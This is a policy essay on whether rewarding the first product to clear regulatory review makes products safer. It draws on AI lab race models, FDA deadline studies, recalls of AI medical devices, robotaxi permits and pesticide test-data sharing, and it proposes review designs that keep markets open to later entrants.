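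### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). He suspects that a leading company wants rules its rivals will struggle to meet. Several other companies' leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. Their support fits Sacks's theory, since established firms gain most from a barrier to entry, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who build AI systems think the systems are becoming dangerous. By contrast, the November plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

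Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules strict enough to keep rivals out, while safety advocates accuse it of wanting rules weak enough to leave it alone. The two accusations can't both be true of one text, but the texts differ. The October draft gives a regulator no control over who may enter the market, though a company seeking protection from competitors would ask for that control. It mostly protects developers from the government. Hashim reads it as the work of a company defending itself after a capricious administration targeted it.

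The November plan looks more like regulatory capture, because on-site evaluators and compulsory testing add fixed costs that a leading developer can afford more easily than its rivals. But the plan would also restrict training, where the leaders spend most, and a delay that applied only to the leader would help its rivals. Sacks's accusation would be much stronger if the eventual bill set thresholds low enough to cover small developers, or exempted models already on sale. Anthropic's June framework includes neither provision, and it calls for officials to hold models of equal capability to the same standard.

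The current arrangement favours incumbents more than any of the public proposals would, because large developers can read the framework and newcomers can't. Nobody has shown how keeping the whole text from smaller American companies makes a model safer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Officials have a good reason to classify the cyber tests, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for them, but that reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the appeal process or the definition of a covered model.

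Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are working on another bill with the majority leader, John Thune. Semafor reported that it is the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz has said it will address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Frontier labs and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft while it was still private.

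## Whether the reward for being first makes products safer

A company that expects to have a market to itself for a few years can afford a long and expensive trial. This is the usual argument for letting pioneers keep a head start, and the reason drug makers get data exclusivity. But rewarding whoever passes first also tempts companies to apply before they have finished testing, and perhaps to stop improving the product once they have clearance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

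Both arguments can be right, because they describe different reviews. A lot depends on how likely a half-tested product is to pass.

### Filing now or testing first

A small invented model shows why. A company has a product that it could submit today, and it would pass with probability p0. If it spends c on several more months of testing, it would pass with probability p1. The chance that no rival wins clearance in those months is q. Being first is worth F and being second is worth S, and a company that misses first place ends up second. Then

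value of filing now = S + p0(F − S)

value of testing first = S + q·p1(F − S) − c

Subtracting one from the other, testing pays when

(q·p1 − p0)(F − S) > c

F − S is the prize for being first. The first bracket is how much testing changes the company's chance of winning that prize. A larger prize strengthens the case for testing when the bracket is positive, and the case for filing at once when it is negative.

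Suppose testing costs $10 million and q is 70%. A strict review rarely passes a half-tested product, while a lax one usually does.

| | Strict review | Lax review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing now (p0) | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of passing after testing (p1) | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of being first after testing (q·p1) | 56% | 66.5% |
| Net gain from testing if the prize is $20 million | −$2.8 million | −$10.7 million |
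| Net gain from testing if the prize is $60 million | +$11.6 million | −$12.1 million |

Under the strict review, tripling the prize turns testing from a loss into a profit. Under the lax review, tripling it slightly worsens the return on testing, and no prize is big enough to help. The company already has a 70% chance of being first, and delaying release to test would lower that chance to 66.5%.

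Whether testing pays depends as much on rivals as on the review. It can pay only if q is greater than p0/p1, which is 25% under the strict review and about 74% under the lax one. If a close rival lowers q to 30%, testing is worthwhile even under the strict review only if the prize is more than $250 million. But a strict review also raises q, because a rival that files in haste will probably fail. If the rival's half-tested product also has a 20% chance of passing, q rises to 80%.

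The model leaves out lawsuits and recalls, which give companies a reason to test regardless of what the reviewer thinks. It also assumes that testing makes a product safer as well as more likely to pass review. If the review measures the wrong thing, a larger reward for being first leads companies to put more effort into the wrong thing. For some products, the reward may be too small to do much good or harm. Followers of a De Novo device, for example, can use the cheaper 510(k) route straight away, so F − S may be small.

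### Races without a referee

Economists have built more elaborate models of competition between AI developers, but most leave out a regulator who can refuse a product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable, but the share for safety research is fixed at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize against a rival by 2.5.

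Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. A lab in this model will accept one more month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard, a running sum of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ (kappa) measures how much a month's lead matters (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (here a half). With three labs, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A common rule that slowed all the labs together would be worth accepting for a cut of only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground to a rival. Most of the gap between 8.3% and 0.25% comes from the 7.5% term, the reward for being ahead.

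| Case in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a lead half as valuable | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, with no reward for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages above are not forecasts. Gan then set κ so that the labs would race at that speed, which meant the contest for the prize was bound to explain a large part of the result. How large a part depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan does that first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates.

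The model is more useful for judging safety tests that do nothing to slow the race. When Gan requires every lab in the model to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. But the labs also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, giving up part of the safety gain to go faster. Gan expects the same effect from the audits in September's White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

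Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about self-interest in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, whereas Gan's labs each pick one research share and keep it. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium because each firm does better by holding back. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal progress for a while, since it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

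That result depends on the disaster hurting both firms. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses, only the winner risks a setback. Each round, a company chooses a safe step, which moves it forward by 1 at some cost, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5. The leader takes the prize after an unknown number of rounds, then faces a risk of a setback that grows with the number of unsafe steps it took. A company that expects to lose therefore has little reason to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who had fallen behind in a similar game took unsafe steps more often. The finding is exploratory and the game is stylised, but it suggests that a prize for being first may reduce caution most in the company that is second.

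### Licences without a race

Two models of licensing leave open whether the reward for being first makes products safer. Carpenter's model of drug approval explains how long a regulator waits for evidence about a product whose danger is already fixed, so the reward can't lead the company to make it safer. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, the seller chooses how much to reduce harm but has no competitors to beat.

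The first seller must meet a minimum standard of openness to inspection before anyone will buy its AI system. It does no more than that, because more openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. How much it spends on preventing harm depends on whether anyone would find out about the harm. Customers watch the system less closely once switching is expensive, because evidence of a fault is of little use to them if they can't leave.

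The worked example starts with a 60% chance of harm, which would be worth eliminating entirely. If customers are heavily locked in and there are no independent audits, the seller cuts the risk only to 37%. Making it much easier to switch lowers the risk to 27%, and adding strong independent audits as well eliminates it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a product could keep meeting every visible requirement while its maker did less and less about safety. If a head start leaves a pioneer with locked-in customers, it could weaken the pioneer's reasons to improve in this way.

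### What deadlines did to drug safety

The best evidence on haste is about regulators. Drug companies have paid the FDA user fees since 1992, and in return the agency aims to decide on each application within a fixed time. The limit was originally 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs. Congress cut the standard limit to 10 months in 1997.

In a 2008 study, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and Carpenter admitted to missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. He replied that the agency's own records had missed some too. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between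 FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later received such a warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others.

That is roughly 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a few cases could change the percentages a lot. A longer follow-up covering 337 drugs, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), had similar results. For drugs approved just before the deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times higher and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times higher. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made decisions. Once they applied, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve a waiting priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth, a jump that did not exist before the law.

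The drugs that reached the deadline weren't a random sample, and difficult applications may take longer. But the comparison group includes drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which were presumably some of the hardest cases. The drugs approved just before the deadline were also no more likely to be the first in their class, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, so novelty doesn't explain the pattern.

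Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of review, when reviewers settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. In 2003, staff told government inspectors that they were rushing to finish labels.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found something similar with no legal deadline involved. Around the world, approvals surge in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in those surges are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. There is no obvious reason why dangerous drugs would be due for a decision just before a holiday, which strengthens the case that haste is the cause.

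This evidence shows that a hurried review lets more problems through, which means a higher p0 in the small model. It doesn't show that companies tested less because they wanted to be first. But if companies know that a half-tested product is more likely to pass near a deadline, they gain less from testing it properly. The 30-day limit on the US review of frontier models could put officials under the same pressure.

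### Recalls of AI devices

Most AI medical devices take the 510(k) route, which doesn't require companies to test their products prospectively on patients. That route looks more like the model's lax review than its strict one.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty.

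Recalls were even more strongly linked to the type of company. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch quickly, which would fit the argument about haste. Another possible explanation is that public companies include the big makers of scanners and monitors, which sell far more units and whose products can fail in more ways than software can.

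A newer study partly supports the more ordinary explanation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the gap between clinically tested and untested devices shrank. For a typical radiology device with hardware, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with heavily overlapping margins of error.

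Untested devices probably cause somewhat more problems, though 43 recalled devices are too few to show how much. Recalls are also a poor measure of safety here, because a company can recall a device only after someone notices a fault, and nobody may ever notice that a triage program misses one stroke in ten. Neither study records whether a device was first of its kind, so neither can show whether pioneers hurry more than followers.

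### What companies do after clearance

Few companies go on to show that their AI devices help patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list in December 2025. They linked only 34 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had results published in a journal, and three had been tested in a trial whose main measure was an outcome patients would care about, such as survival or serious illness. Most of the other trials measured how accurately the software read a scan or signal.

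The true number is probably higher than three, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries of cleared devices, which wouldn't list a trial that began after clearance. They also searched the medical literature by device name, which may have caught some of those trials. Even if the true number is several times higher, well over a thousand devices have no such evidence.

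Abulibdeh and colleagues blame financial incentives. Start-ups depend on repeated funding rounds, and investors value them much more for milestones such as FDA clearance than for proof that patients benefit. A long trial is expensive and might produce unfavorable results. They add that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not outcome evidence exists. That is true of some devices, but Heartflow kept sponsoring studies after its clearance because insurers wanted more evidence.

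The drug market also gives pioneers a reason to keep testing their products. The pioneers in Cha and Yu's data gained most by winning approval for further uses, which usually takes new trials. In both cases, companies had to provide more evidence before they could earn more. Makers of AI devices often face no such requirement, and they can be slow to resolve problems even after a recall. In Lee and colleagues' data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

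Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The first company cleared would then need that data to keep its position, so a larger reward for being first would give it more reason to test.

### Permits that a regulator can take back

A clearance that can be withdrawn affects a company's incentive to spend on safety for as long as its product is on sale. Suppose another hypothetical company spends $500,000 a month on keeping its service safe, and stopping would raise the monthly chance of a year-long suspension from 1% to 5%. If the company makes $4 million a month in profit, a suspension would cost it $48 million, so the extra 4 percentage points of risk have an expected cost of $1.92 million a month, and it should keep spending. If it makes only $1 million a month, the expected cost is $480,000, slightly less than it would save by stopping.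 A bigger reward for having the market therefore gives a company more to lose by neglecting safety, but only if the clearance can be withdrawn.

In June 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, became the first company that California allowed to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel. Its rival Waymo got the same permission in August 2023. That October, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

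Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, by which time the 14-month head start no longer gave it any advantage. The threat of suspension hadn't been enough to prevent the accident or to make the company candid about it. If anything, a company whose entire business depends on a permit has a strong motive to play down its accidents, so a regulator that can withdraw the permit needs a source of information the company doesn't control.

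Waymo's case is milder. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways (Fortune, November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It also paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country but kept its city service, which gives more than half a million rides a week.

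The partial ban was probably a better tool than a full suspension would have been. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is roughly right, taking the cars off city streets would have put many passengers back into more dangerous cars. A regulator that can only revoke a whole permit may hesitate to act in such a case, and the company will know that. By barring Waymo only from freeways, California could penalise the particular failure without stopping the rest of the service. It isn't clear yet how much this will change Waymo's behaviour.

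### Fewer competitors

If clearance keeps rivals out, the pioneer has less reason to hurry. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The dangerous period lasts almost 28 months with two labs, 18 with three, and less than 15 with four or five. The formula for the hurdle implies that a single lab would go as slowly as the common rule requires. Gan's paper also cites a different model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting a fixed amount of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

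These results assume that the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many labs there are, so the number of labs matters only through competition. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed hazard of its own, labs may research more cautiously as rivals join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

Cruise best illustrates the argument against having fewer competitors. When California suspended Cruise's permits, people in San Francisco could still take a driverless taxi because the state had cleared Waymo two months earlier. Had Cruise's early permit kept Waymo out, the state would have had to choose between tolerating a service it considered unsafe and having none. Customers with only one supplier are in the same position. They can complain but can't leave, and in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* the seller does less because they can't leave.

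Who gets hurt probably determines which effect matters more. In Gan's model, a disaster at any lab harms everybody, so an extra lab adds danger even for people who never use its products, and a careful competitor can't protect them from a reckless one. A bad stroke-detection program, by contrast, mostly harms patients at the hospitals that bought it. Those hospitals can switch if a safer program is on sale, but not if a rule leaves them with only the first program cleared. Some products do both kinds of harm. A driverless taxi can injure pedestrians as well as the passengers who chose to ride in it.

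## Rules that keep markets open to later entrants

Regulators can make it easier for a safer rival to reach the market without lowering the standard a product has to meet. They can reduce the advantages that a pioneer or incumbent gets from the regulatory process, such as sole use of its test data, a better place in the queue or an exemption from new requirements. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from pesticides, satellites and generic drugs.

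### Paying for a rival's test data

No company may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency has registered it. The economist Richard Just, in *The Welfare Economics of Sharing Fixed Costs of Product Safety Regulation*, puts the cost of the required tests at up to $30–50 million. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act lets a later entrant cite the first company's tests instead of repeating them, on terms set out in the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*.

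For 10 years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, other applicants need the owner's permission to rely on the data behind that registration. The owner can gain up to three more years by registering the product for minor uses. Once this exclusive period ends, any applicant can cite the data if it offers to pay the owner. The data become free to use 15 years after the owner submitted them.

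The two periods start on different dates, so the time in which followers can pay for access is usually shorter than five years. Suppose a company submits its tests in January 2027 and the EPA registers the product in January 2029. Followers need the company's permission to cite the tests until January 2039. For the next three years, until January 2042, they can cite them without permission if they offer to pay. Data that the EPA demands later, to keep an existing registration in force, have no exclusive period, so followers can cite them immediately if they offer to pay.

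After a follower delivers its offer, the two companies have 90 days to agree on a price or on a way of setting one. Either can then ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision is final unless there was fraud or misconduct. The EPA decides on the follower's application without waiting for the price, so the owner can't keep a rival out of the market by prolonging the negotiations. An owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a follower that refuses loses its registration.

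The scheme took more than a decade to start working. Congress created it in 1972, but data owners kept their tests out of it by labelling them trade secrets. Congress ended this practice in 1978. Owners then challenged the scheme as unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court largely upheld it in 1984 and 1985, according to a 1986 law journal article, *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*.

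### What followers had to pay

FIFRA doesn't define fair compensation, and arbitrators have disagreed about it. In the best-known case, PPG relied on Stauffer's tests of a weedkiller and reached the market five years earlier than it could have with its own. The arbitrators valued those five years at about $14 million, while half the cost of the tests was about $1.5 million. They awarded Stauffer half the cost of the tests plus a royalty of 15 cents per pound on PPG's sales from 1983 to 1992, according to the court record in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986). Just's work lists other awards.

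| Case | Year | Test cost, according to the owner | Payment claimed | Payment awarded | Award as share of test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciba-Geigy v. Farmland | 1980 | $2.6 million | $8.1 million | $0.24 million | 9% |
| Stauffer v. PPG | 1983 | $2.9 million | $1.5 million plus a royalty | $1.5 million plus a royalty | 50%, plus the royalty |
| American Cyanamid v. Aceto | 1987 | $3.3 million | $2.0 million | $1.1 million | 35% |
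| Ciba-Geigy v. Drexel | 1994 | $25.1 million | $6.7 million | $2.1 million | 9% |

A follower therefore has to promise payment before it knows how much it will owe, which Just compares to signing a blank cheque. The uncertainty matters most to small companies. Just estimates that a generic pesticide maker usually earns less than $1 million a year from a product, so a claim of several million dollars could exceed all its future profit. Farmers lose when such a company stays out of the market. In six cases that Just lists, prices fell 10–39% after generic makers entered.

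Splitting the cost equally also rewards waiting. The first follower owes half, the next a third and the next a quarter, so each would rather let another enter first. Just prefers shares based on sales, which the US law on toxic chemicals uses. The EPA reported in 1990 that companies testing chemicals under that law had always agreed on the shares among themselves. Supporters of equal shares reply that sharing by sales subsidises weak competitors.

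### Why payment could suit AI tests

Under free copying, as in the 510(k) system, the pioneer pays to establish what counts as proof and followers contribute nothing, while data exclusivity makes each follower repeat the work or wait. Repeating AI tests can be wasteful, since a second maker of scan-reading software would have to collect thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses from many hospitals again. Repeating tests for the most dangerous capabilities could also add risk. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires expert questions that few people should see, and more people would see such questions if a second set had to be written.

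Payment avoids both problems, but the pesticide scheme would need one big change for AI. A later entrant would pay to run its own product through the test, rather than to rely on the original product's results. A generic pesticide contains the same active ingredient as the original, so the original's results apply to it. Two AI products that do the same job can fail in different ways, so Heartflow's accuracy is not evidence of Elucid's. Buyers would also benefit, because they could compare products on the same cases.

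The pioneer shouldn't hold the test cases, because it could choose ones that suit its own product. A follower that received the cases could train its software on them. An independent laboratory could keep the cases and test every product on them. It would also make sense to drop the ten years of exclusive use. A pesticide can sell for decades, but an AI product would go through many generations in ten years.

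### Public methods and published reasons

A follower can save a lot of time if it knows what the regulator will accept, as Stern's results on FDA guidelines suggest. Pioneers also benefit if the regulator publishes its evaluation method before they apply. Publishing the reasons for each decision mostly helps followers, and the pioneer loses exclusive use of some of the knowledge it paid for.

FIFRA requires the EPA to publish guidelines on the information it needs and, within 30 days of registering a pesticide, to release the data that the registration called for, apart from protected details such as manufacturing processes. Publication harms the data's owner less than it would elsewhere, because a rival that reads the data must still pay before relying on them.

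The American College of Radiology has proposed modest disclosure rules for AI medical devices. Under its proposal, makers of any products the FDA exempted from review would have had to post a public "model card" describing the product, along with summaries of their monitoring plans and results. The college also wanted a national registry to compare how each product performs at different hospitals. These records could help later entrants even for products that still need review, because evidence of how one product fails in practice shows the next company what to test.

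A regulator can keep test questions secret and still publish the type of test, the passing score, the deadlines and the reasons for refusal. US officials have not published these for frontier models.

### Reviewing applicants in groups

When a regulator handles applications strictly in order, a company can gain months by filing a day earlier. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite systems in the United States, avoids this by considering applications in rounds. Under the procedure described in the FCC's *Revising Spectrum Sharing Rules for Non-Geostationary Orbit, Fixed-Satellite Service Systems* (2023), the first application in a band of radio frequencies opened a round, and the FCC set a deadline for others to join. OneWeb opened a round in 2016 and 11 more companies joined, according to Payload, a space industry news site.

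Systems in the same round have equal rights. If they can't agree on how to avoid interference, they split the disputed frequencies equally while the interference lasts. The company that launched first gets only the right to choose its portion first.

Grid operators are making a similar change. A 2023 federal order requires them to study power plants' connection requests in clusters, replacing first-come, first-served with what the law firm Hunton calls "first-ready, first served" in *FERC'S Order No. 2023 Aims at Improving and Expediting the Generator Interconnection Process*. Clusters can cause their own delays, though, because if one project withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the study for the rest, according to JD Supra's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023*.

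AI products don't interfere with one another as satellites do, so reviewing their applications in groups would mainly be useful where reviewers are scarce or where the first clearance brings a special right. The regulator would have to announce a group's decisions on the same day, or the company with the simplest application would still get ahead. The regulator would also need to be able to move an incomplete application to the next group so that it didn't hold up the others.

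Reviewing applications in groups delays the earliest applicant. If groups closed every three months, a company that was ready on the first day would wait about 90 days before its review began. Monthly groups would cut that wait to 30 days, but fewer rivals would be ready to join each one.

### End dates for old advantages

Satellite companies licensed in earlier rounds also had priority over those licensed in later ones, with no end date. In 2023 the FCC limited this priority to ten years, counted from the first licence in the later round. The limit applies to existing licence holders as well as new ones, so it is a useful precedent for ending an exemption that companies already have.

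The companies' positions depended largely on whether they had entered early or late. OneWeb, which had opened the 2016 round, opposed any end date, while Amazon's Kuiper, a later entrant, wanted a short one. SpaceX also supported an end date, although it already had thousands of satellites in orbit. Opponents argued that the rule would disrupt existing services, discourage investment and tempt newcomers to stall negotiations until the protection ran out. Proposed protection periods ranged from six to 15 years. The FCC chose to count from the later round so that established companies would have time to see which rivals were actually building systems.

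Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, accepted that priority gives pioneers the certainty to invest, but said a permanent advantage "shuts out would-be competitors", according to RCR Wireless' *FCC revamps satellite spectrum-sharing rules*. Converge Digest reported that the FCC later rejected OneWeb's request to reconsider. It is too early to judge the rule's effect, because the round after OneWeb's opened in 2017, so no protection under the rule can have expired before 2027. The rule also favors incumbents more than it first appears to, because the ten-year period starts again with every new round and the newest entrants always begin at a disadvantage.

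In July 2026 the FCC changed how satellite companies get priority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* (2026), a company that wants priority must now join an annual round and post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as the company launches its satellites. It must deploy half its system within six years and the rest within nine, and may lose its place if it misses the six-year target. A company that doesn't want priority can skip the round and the bond.

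The EU AI Act's open-ended exemption for older high-risk systems could also have an end date. If the date were December 2030, Hazel, the invented maker of an exempt hiring tool, would have three years to meet the requirements that Rowan met from the start. Some makers would withdraw old products instead of paying for the work, which would hurt customers with no good substitute. Others might be unable to find a notified body with time to assess their products. Setting earlier dates for older products would spread out the demand for assessments.

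Old clearances can also become outdated as a regulator learns more. Under FIFRA, the EPA can ask every company that sells an existing pesticide for new data. Each company has 90 days to show that it is obtaining the data, or the EPA can move to suspend its registration. The companies can share the cost and all rely on the results. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* applies the payment rules to these reviews too, so a company that produced the new evidence can recover part of its cost from those that cite it. A similar requirement for new data on AI devices would end the advantage of having passed an easier test earlier.

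### Queues, fees and thresholds

More money for reviewers doesn't always shorten the wait for approval. In 2012 Congress let the FDA charge fees to generic drug makers so it could hire more staff. Over the next three years the median wait rose from 32 months to 42, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021). In 2017 the agency began prioritizing drugs with three or fewer approved makers. Average monthly approvals rose from 54 in the two years before May 2017 to 73 in the next two, then fell to 61.

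The FDA also got a new commissioner that spring who wanted faster approvals, so the priority rule may deserve only part of the credit. But the rule sent reviewers to the applications that mattered most for competition. According to FDA figures that Mulligan cites, a generic sold for only 6% less than the brand when it was the only generic, and for 48% less when there were two. *Does Entry Remedy Collusion?* (Starc and Wollmann, 2022), a study of price fixing among generic makers, found that approval delayed most new entrants by two to four years, and that cutting one or two years from that would have been worth at least $597 million to consumers.

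AI regulators could copy the priority rule with few extra resources by reviewing the second and third products in a category before the tenth. The first company would have less time alone on the market, but later entrants would still face the same test. Where companies have to use outside assessors, authorising more of them would also help, provided that the new assessors are competent and can't win business by being lenient.

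Lower review fees give later entrants limited help, because producing the evidence usually costs more than the review. Waiving the FDA's fee for a simple generic drug, for example, would save its maker only about a tenth of the total cost. Sharing the cost of testing, or giving small companies free advice before they design their studies, would probably help more.

Size thresholds exempt smaller companies from the cost of compliance. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that California and New York require only the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. It is too early to tell whether small developers benefit from these exemptions. Ramzanali and Lenhart also argue that rules for a few frontier companies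 leave other barriers in place, because large technology companies control much of the data, cloud computing and app distribution that newcomers need.

A threshold makes most sense when risk grows with the developer's size. That is roughly true of frontier models, which take huge amounts of computing power to train, but not of stroke software, which can miss a blocked artery whether its maker has 10 employees or 10,000. For products like this, a regulator can simplify the paperwork for a small company but should keep the same test. A company that grows past a threshold also needs time to comply, or it may avoid growing.

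### Rewards that leave rivals alone

Governments can reward companies for good work without protecting them from competitors. Since 2007 the FDA has given priority review vouchers to some companies that win approval for drugs against neglected tropical diseases, and Congress later extended the program to rare childhood diseases. The holder can sell the voucher or use it to have another drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten. Vouchers have sold for about $67 million to $350 million.

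The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2020 that the few studies of vouchers had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but they had an interest in keeping the scheme. Novartis won the first voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug that patients in other countries had used for years, so the voucher can't have prompted the research.

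A voucher also rewards approval, which isn't the same as safety. In *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*, Sachs, Price and Zettler describe how the FDA approved Exondys 51, a muscular dystrophy drug, in 2016, partly on the basis of a trial with 12 patients. Supporters inside the agency argued that approval would keep research in the field alive. Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, warned that it would encourage other companies to apply before they had done the work. Sachs and colleagues conclude that the agency shouldn't weigh innovation when it judges whether a drug is safe and effective.

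An AI voucher would be safer if companies earned it after clearance, for example by publishing two years of monitoring results that met a set standard. But the most likely buyers would be large companies, and buying a place at the front of the queue would bring back the advantage that group review removes. Everyone else would also wait longer unless the regulator hired more staff. A cash prize would reward the same work without either problem.

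### Who would go first?

If followers can use a pioneer's tests, learn from its mistakes and get quick reviews, a company may reasonably decide to go second. Among the heart devices Stern studied, small companies already made up a smaller share of pioneers than of followers. The danger is that every company waits and patients get no product, and it is greatest for products that need long, expensive trials.

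Some evidence supports the objection. In Mulligan's model of the drug market, easier entry for generics discourages the development of new drugs, but consumers gain more from the extra competition than they lose in innovation. That result doesn't generalize far, because generics arrive after the pioneer has had years of patent protection. Makers of AI devices have also kept going first without any exclusivity. Patents, early customers and investors' enthusiasm seem to have been enough incentive for many of them, but might not be enough for a product that needs a three-year trial.

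Where the reward is too small, a regulator could add a short period of exclusivity. Judging by Cha and Yu's drug data, 12 months as the only supplier might pay for a test without creating a lasting advantage. The drawback is that customers would have no other supplier that year.

Governments could also pay for the first tests. This suits tests that every product in a class will need. FIFRA already lets any applicant cite government studies without paying. Taxpayers would bear the risk that the product fails, and officials would have to choose which tests to fund, but the pioneer would no longer pay for its rivals' entry.

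Faster review for pioneers would make up for the months they spend working out what counts as proof. The extra speed should come from more staff and early meetings, not tighter deadlines. All these measures have to leave pioneers a large enough reward, because even a strict review encourages testing only if the reward is large enough, as the earlier testing example showed. Cutting the head start too far could therefore reduce safety where the review is good.

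### A design for one class of products

This example uses invented figures. Hospitals spend $40 million a year on software that tells emergency departments which patients can safely wait. A proper test of such software needs 40,000 patient records with known outcomes, which cost $8 million to collect.

The regulator publishes the test method and passing score, and agrees on the $8 million budget with the first applicant in advance so that nobody can inflate the bill. An independent laboratory keeps the records and charges $500,000 to test a product on them. Applications close every three months, and the regulator announces each group's results together, with reasons. If several companies in the first group pass, they split the cost and the reward.

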